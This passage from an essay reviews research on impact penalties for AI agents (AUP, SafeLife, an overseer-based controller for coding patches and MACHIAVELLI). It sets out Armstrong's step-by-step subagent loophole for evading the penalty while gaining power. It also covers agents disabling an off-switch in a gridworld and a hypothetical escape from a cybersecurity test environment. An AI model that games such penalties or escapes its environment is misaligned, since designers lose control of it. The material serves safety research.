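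The table also shows how many issues a system would solve on average if it ignored the overseers and chose randomly between the thorough and baseline patches, with the odds set to give the same rate of vulnerable patches. This comparison is calculated here from the published results.

| Target | Vulnerable patches chosen | Issues solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always baseline | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
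| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The controller came close to its targets, but choosing patches with the overseers solved only about one to four more issues out of 300 than random choice. Most of the reduction in vulnerable patches came from choosing the baseline more often. The medium-effort patch never contained a planted vulnerability, so always choosing it would have been another useful comparison.

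The controller has an advantage over odds fixed in advance because it can respond when conditions change. Overman and Bayati raised the chance of a planted vulnerability from 20% to 80% partway through one test. With a target of 5%, the controller kept the rate at 6.1% during the riskier period, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote whose threshold also adjusted over time.

They also varied the number of overseers, using GPT-5.4 as the coding agent and GPT-5.4-mini as the reviewer. With a target of 5%, the vulnerability rate was 7.1% with one overseer and 4.7% with ten. A single score can therefore be enough to control the rate approximately, but this doesn't show that a single random reward detects side effects, because the overseers' scores are informed assessments of a patch and the controller receives feedback on whether its choice was harmful.

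The second experiment used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that records ethical violations such as stealing and deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose actions while five Haiku 4.5 overseers scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In *Pendragon Rising*, a target of 10% reduced the violation rate from 30% to 8.2% and the average reward from 435 to 332. The baseline alone earned 250. Choosing randomly between the unrestricted agent and the baseline for each playthrough would earn about 301 at the same violation rate, so the overseers seem to have helped more here than in the coding test. But rewards varied considerably across the ten runs.

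In both experiments, the auxiliary scores were neither random nor estimates of the agent's power. The penalty keeps AUP's comparison with a baseline but measures disagreement in the overseers' ratings. Because the penalty uses absolute values, it also applies to a patch that the overseers consider safer than the baseline.

Overman and Bayati used auxiliary Q-values in a smaller comparison with AUP. An agent crossed a 10-by-12 grid containing eight species, whose numbers rose in summer and fell in winter. Each auxiliary reward penalized harm to one species. AUP with a fixed λ harmed at least one animal on 22.5% of steps and earned a total reward of 62. With an adjustable λ, the harm rate was 22.9% and the total reward was 70. Adjusting λ also reduced the standard deviation of the harm rate across runs from 1.3 to 0.1 percentage points.

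These Q-values estimate the agent's ability to pursue other goals, but those goals are to avoid harming the animals that the designers want to protect. A similar penalty in SafeLife would single out green cells. Adjusting λ when risk changes helps in the gridworld, but the experiment doesn't test the random rewards that made AUP's original results surprising.

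## What the results leave open for more capable agents

One auxiliary reward was enough in SafeLife partly because the game makes the penalty easy to estimate. The agent can always do nothing, and it can act at random without breaking anything real. A network can learn usable auxiliary Q-values in a million steps, and any damage happens near the agent. A factory robot or a program with internet access might have none of these advantages. A more capable agent might also find ways to keep the penalty low while doing what the designers wanted to prevent.

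### When the agent can't do nothing

Turner gave Filan an example of an environment without a no-op. The agent moves down a tree and has to choose a branch at every step, so it always closes off some options. Suppose the first choice is between two branches that each lead to four end points, and each end point has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. If the designer arbitrarily treats going left as the no-op, only going right is penalized. It changes the auxiliary value by about 0.18 on average, although both choices close off four end points.

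Turner suggested that a good default keeps the agent able to pursue whatever goal its designers might give it later. He thought a designer could compute such a default in simple environments by finding the policy that maximizes power over random goals. In the crate level, this policy would go around the crate. Filan pointed out that in the real world it would accumulate resources, which isn't really inaction, and Turner agreed that designers shouldn't use it there. Filan instead proposed a default that maintains the agent's current power. Turner thought this was probably better, but he expected either default to lead an agent to interfere with the sushi on the conveyor belt, because saving the sushi keeps more options open.

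Some decisions have no safe default. Turner expects impact penalties to work badly when an agent has to make irreversible choices quickly and the right choice depends on what people want. For example, a car that must swerve into either a fence or a parked van can't wait for its owner to say which matters more.

### Exploring at random

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an AUP agent can make damaging mistakes during training. They suggest using the method for robots that can train in a simulator first. This avoids real damage during training, but the simulator has to include the things a robot might damage. For example, if a simulated house has no credit cards, a robot trained there can't learn what it would lose by kicking one under the fridge.

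Random exploration also becomes less informative as tasks require more skill. An agent choosing at random among SafeLife's nine actions would produce a particular sequence of ten actions about once in 3.5 billion attempts. If opening a storeroom required such a sequence, the encoder would almost certainly never train on a view of the inside, even though a skilled agent might spend much of its time there.

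### Keeping the auxiliary Q-values accurate

Because SafeLife's auxiliary Q-values stay fixed while the agent learns the task, they can become outdated as it improves. Suppose a factory robot learns to drive a forklift after its designers freeze the Q-network. Wrecking the forklift would now greatly reduce what the robot could do, but the penalty might be small because the network was trained before the robot could drive.

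Training the auxiliary network throughout would help with this. Turner and colleagues also suggest training a network to directly estimate the difference in value between acting and doing nothing, instead of subtracting one Q-value from another. If both Q-values are about 30 and the true difference is 0.3, a 1% error in either one is as large as the difference itself.

In 2019, Turner listed possible objections to this line of research in *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*. One was that a penalty might miss important effects if the agent can't predict them nearly as well as a human. Another was that a clean measure of impact might be possible only for powerful agents. If so, designers face a trade-off, because an agent that predicts the effects of its actions well is also better at finding loopholes in the penalty.

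### Small changes and distant effects

When Turner and colleagues announced the SafeLife paper, a commenter objected that the encoder might ignore small changes that matter a great deal, such as the agent killing one person among many. This concern is reasonable because an encoder that has to summarize the whole view in one number can usually reconstruct it more accurately by tracking larger features. A SafeLife agent sees a window of 25 by 25 cells, so one cell takes up only 0.16% of the view. Longer encodings could preserve more detail, but in SafeLife they mostly led to more side effects.

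Turner replied that he didn't understand the encoder well enough to make a specific prediction, though he expected smaller changes in attainable utility to be harder to detect. He thought distance would be a bigger problem, because a robot that moves around freely could have a large effect on something a mile away without any change in its auxiliary value estimates.

Discounting reduces the weight of distant effects just as it does delayed ones, because distant damage changes the encoder reward only through what the agent would see if it went there. SafeLife barely tests this, because the agent's 25-by-25 view covers 92% of a board the size of Wainwright and Eckersley's test levels.

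For a software agent, an effect is distant if it occurs outside the system used to compute the auxiliary reward. Suppose an agent taking a cybersecurity test breaks out of the test environment and into another company's systems. If the auxiliary reward depends only on the test environment, the attainable value of that reward might change very little, because the harm is outside that environment.

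### Gaining ability without changing the auxiliary value

These problems could make the penalty inaccurate by accident, but a capable agent could also make it inaccurate on purpose. The penalty applies to changes in the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary rewards and doesn't directly limit its ability to pursue its task. The two abilities usually rise together, since money and equipment help with most goals. But an agent that can earn more reward by becoming more able to pursue its task has an incentive to look for ways to raise that ability without raising the other.

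In 2020, Turner described a way for an agent to avoid the penalty. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent remains switched on. The agent builds a machine that monitors it and, if it starts pursuing survival, limits it to the survival prospects it had at the beginning. The agent's attainable survival reward then stays constant, so it can gain any amount of power without a penalty.

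In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) worked through a similar loophole in a gridworld. A robot gets its task reward by reaching a blue button. The only auxiliary reward function gives 1 the first time any robot reaches a red button. The parts for a second robot, or subagent, are next to the first robot.

Suppose the red button is eight steps away and the discount factor is 0.97. The robot's best plan for the auxiliary reward is to walk straight there, which is worth 0.97⁸, or about 0.78. The robot can then escape the penalty as follows:

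1. It assembles the subagent. It stays eight steps from the red button, so the auxiliary value is the same as if it had done nothing.
2. It programs the subagent to wait for two turns and then do whatever best serves the robot's own goal.
3. It switches the subagent on. The auxiliary value still doesn't change, because the robot could walk to the red button as before and the waiting subagent would neither help nor get in the way.
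4. It does nothing from then on. With the stepwise baseline, doing nothing never incurs a penalty, so the subagent can do as it likes.

In more complicated environments, the robot could program the subagent to respond if the robot ever pursued the auxiliary reward, helping or hindering it just enough to keep the auxiliary value constant. The robot never pursues that reward, so this instruction doesn't restrict the subagent in practice.

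Comparing several steps of inaction, as full AUP did in the gridworlds, closes part of this loophole. Because the robot really is doing nothing, the subagent can't behave well in the comparison and differently in reality. But Armstrong argues that a subagent can still weaken the penalty.

In his example, the penalty applies to gains in ability relative to having done nothing since the start. The short route to the blue button passes near the red one, so taking it would make the robot more able to reach the red button and trigger a penalty. The robot takes a long detour instead. A subagent that the robot can't command can take the short route as long as it doesn't press the red button, because the robot itself gets no closer to that button.

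The robot may not need a subagent. If it could disable its own ability to turn, it could walk straight down the short corridor without becoming more able to reach the red button. Armstrong concludes that an agent can evade any penalty based on its possible future actions by restricting those actions.

Armstrong acknowledges that the subagent has to satisfy many conditions, especially when there are many auxiliary rewards. He still expects a capable agent to manage this, and notes that it only has to reduce the penalty, not eliminate it. With a single auxiliary reward, as in SafeLife, the agent has only one value to hold constant. Using one reward means AUP takes little compute, but it probably also makes AUP easier to circumvent.

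Rohin Shah, who summarized much of the research in the Alignment Newsletter, agreed with the objection. He wrote that AUP measures a proxy for power that "falls apart under adversarial optimization", meaning it fails when an agent searches for ways around it. Shah thinks the ability to pursue a set of auxiliary rewards is normally a reasonable measure of power, but not when an agent can make itself unable to pursue those rewards while remaining able to pursue its own.

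Flo, another contributor to the newsletter, described an agent that commits never to pursue its auxiliary rewards beyond some threshold. Its measured power would be limited, but it would look just as powerful to everyone else and have just as much reason to take power from them. Flo concluded that designers should measure power from people's perspective instead of the agent's. Filan's objection about the vase, that the penalty measures the robot's loss rather than the owner's, suggests the same conclusion.

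### Why the SafeLife agents didn't test this

The agents in SafeLife had little opportunity to game the penalty in these ways, because the game has no parts for building a second agent. Patterns in Conway's Game of Life can carry out any computation on an infinite grid, but SafeLife's levels are small. A PPO agent also doesn't plan around the penalty formula, so it would have to discover a working machine by trial and error.

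The SafeLife agent also had little to gain from a hidden increase in ability, because nothing in the levels lets an agent earn far more than the points for finishing the task. The most accessible loophole was to exploit errors in the fixed Q-network, and the few longer training runs showed no general sign of that. The SafeLife results therefore show how the penalty affects agents that learn from experience in a simple world, but they provide very little evidence about agents that can deliberately search for loopholes.

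### Using the agent's own reward

In 2020, Turner proposed fixing this by dropping the separate auxiliary rewards and using the primary reward in the penalty. He reasoned that an agent seeks power to increase its ability to earn its own reward, so if the penalty applies to gains in exactly that ability, the agent can't increase it without changing the penalty's measure of it.

After several adjustments, he arrived at

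$$\text{penalty}=\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s'_a)]-\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s'_\varnothing)],\,0\big)}{V^*_R(s)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

where R is the primary reward, V* is attainable utility, s′ₐ is the next state if the agent acts and s′∅ is the next state if it does nothing. The numerator is the increase in the agent's ability to earn future task reward. It leaves out reward earned immediately, so the agent isn't penalized for collecting it. The denominator is what the agent loses by doing nothing for one step. Dividing by this loss prevents the penalty from vanishing when each action changes the agent's ability only slightly.

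The tea robot example shows a problem with this formula. At a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's first step toward the living room raises its attainable utility from 0.81 to 0.9, while doing nothing for a step would lower it by 0.081. The penalty is therefore λ × 0.09/0.081, or about 1.1λ. The second step has the same penalty, and the last has none because the run then ends. The table compares the route through the vase to the five-step detour, with later penalties discounted like rewards.

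| What the robot does | Value of the reward | Total penalty | Net value at λ = 0.1 | Net value at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes through the vase | 0.81 | 2.1λ | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| Takes the detour | 0.66 | 2.7λ | 0.39 | −0.70 |
| Stays in the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No value of the penalty weight λ makes the robot take the detour. It breaks the vase if λ is below about 0.38 and stays in the kitchen if λ is higher.

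Krakovna raised the same problem in a forum discussion with Turner. She expected an agent with this penalty either to do nothing or to maximize its reward, depending on λ. She also objected that the own-reward version can't avoid side effects even in principle, whereas random auxiliary rewards have a reasonable chance of covering outcomes that people care about. In one of her examples, an AI earns reward by designing new viruses in a laboratory. The penalty would apply when it read biology textbooks, which make it better at its job. If it accidentally let a virus escape and caused a pandemic, the penalty wouldn't apply, because the pandemic wouldn't help it design more viruses.

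Turner agreed that this version would perform poorly in SafeLife. The SafeLife experiment that used the task reward as the auxiliary reward, with a simpler formula, also failed to reduce side effects. Turner had designed the new version for superhuman agents, which he expected to cause harm mainly by seeking power. Krakovna doubted this, since pandemics and accidental nuclear wars can be catastrophic without anyone trying to take over the world.

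As Krakovna noted, Turner had tested the own-reward version only in the off-switch gridworld. There, the agent disabled its switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, compared with 1 or less for model-free AUP. This is an improvement, but the penalty came from following the best policy for the task before reaching the goal, as the tea robot's does. The test therefore doesn't show that the agent could do useful work without a dangerous gain in power.

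Shah questioned whether the idea of pursuing a goal without becoming more able to pursue it makes sense. Turner gave the example of a factory manager who has to make a lot of paperclips this month but will be fired for increasing production capacity. Shah replied that this seems clear only because people already have a rough idea of what counts as capacity. He wasn't sure whether the manager would be allowed to repair broken machines, make the staff work longer hours or find better steel. Turner called these good questions but still thought the idea had some merit.

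Armstrong also found that a subagent could evade the new version. The agent could program the subagent to hold the agent back for one turn if the subagent is finished on time, but to start work immediately if it is finished one turn late. The delay cancels the advantage of finishing on time, so continuing to build the subagent has the same value as pausing and incurs no penalty. Turner accepted that this problem remained but expected a better design to solve it.

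### How Turner's view changed

Turner was more optimistic about agents below human level. At the end of his 2020 series "Reframing Impact", he gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP would solve side-effect problems for such agents in an extremely wide range of real-world tasks. He gave only a 25% chance that a simple formula could prevent catastrophes by specifying the right objective. Later that year, although the SafeLife experiments had taken less engineering than he expected, he was still somewhat pessimistic about using impact penalties directly on very capable systems.

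Some of his pessimism was about how developers would behave rather than about the formula. His 2019 list included the concern that competitive pressure would encourage developers to cut corners, especially if safety measures took extra computing or training time. In 2021, he told Filan to imagine a knob that sets how much impact an AI may have. Even if the knob worked perfectly, many companies would decide separately how far to turn it, and one bad decision could cause a disaster. If ten companies each had an independent 10% chance of turning it too far, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one did.

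The list also included a quote from the researcher Paul Christiano, who thought people were more likely to lose control of the world gradually than through one AI taking an unexpectedly large action. If people rely on many AI systems to manage a rapidly changing world, it isn't clear that the bad outcomes involve more impact than the good ones. A penalty on large changes might then do little to prevent the bad outcomes.

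By 2021, Turner was inclined to doubt that a utility-maximizing agent could have a clean penalty for seeking power. He also noted that impact penalties don't address inner alignment, the problem of ensuring that a trained agent has the goal its designers intended. Even a perfect AUP reward wouldn't help if training produced an agent that pursued something else.

His later view that reward functions don't specify an agent's goals weakens some of the arguments on both sides. Armstrong's robot evades the penalty because it is trying to maximize its task reward minus the penalty, which a trained network might not be trying to do. But the theoretical case for AUP also assumes an agent that optimizes its reward, so the formula doesn't guarantee that a trained agent will try to preserve its abilities in unfamiliar situations.

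In October 2024, Turner wrote that worrying about a robot that breaks vases to clean a room faster now seemed "quaint". He thought a robot based on a large language model would understand that its owner didn't want broken vases, although it might still break some by misjudging the effects of its actions. He also wrote that research on low-impact agents had not yet mattered for advanced AI. He thought AUP might still be useful for training language-model agents to check with people before taking highly impactful actions, but that simply asking them to check might be enough.
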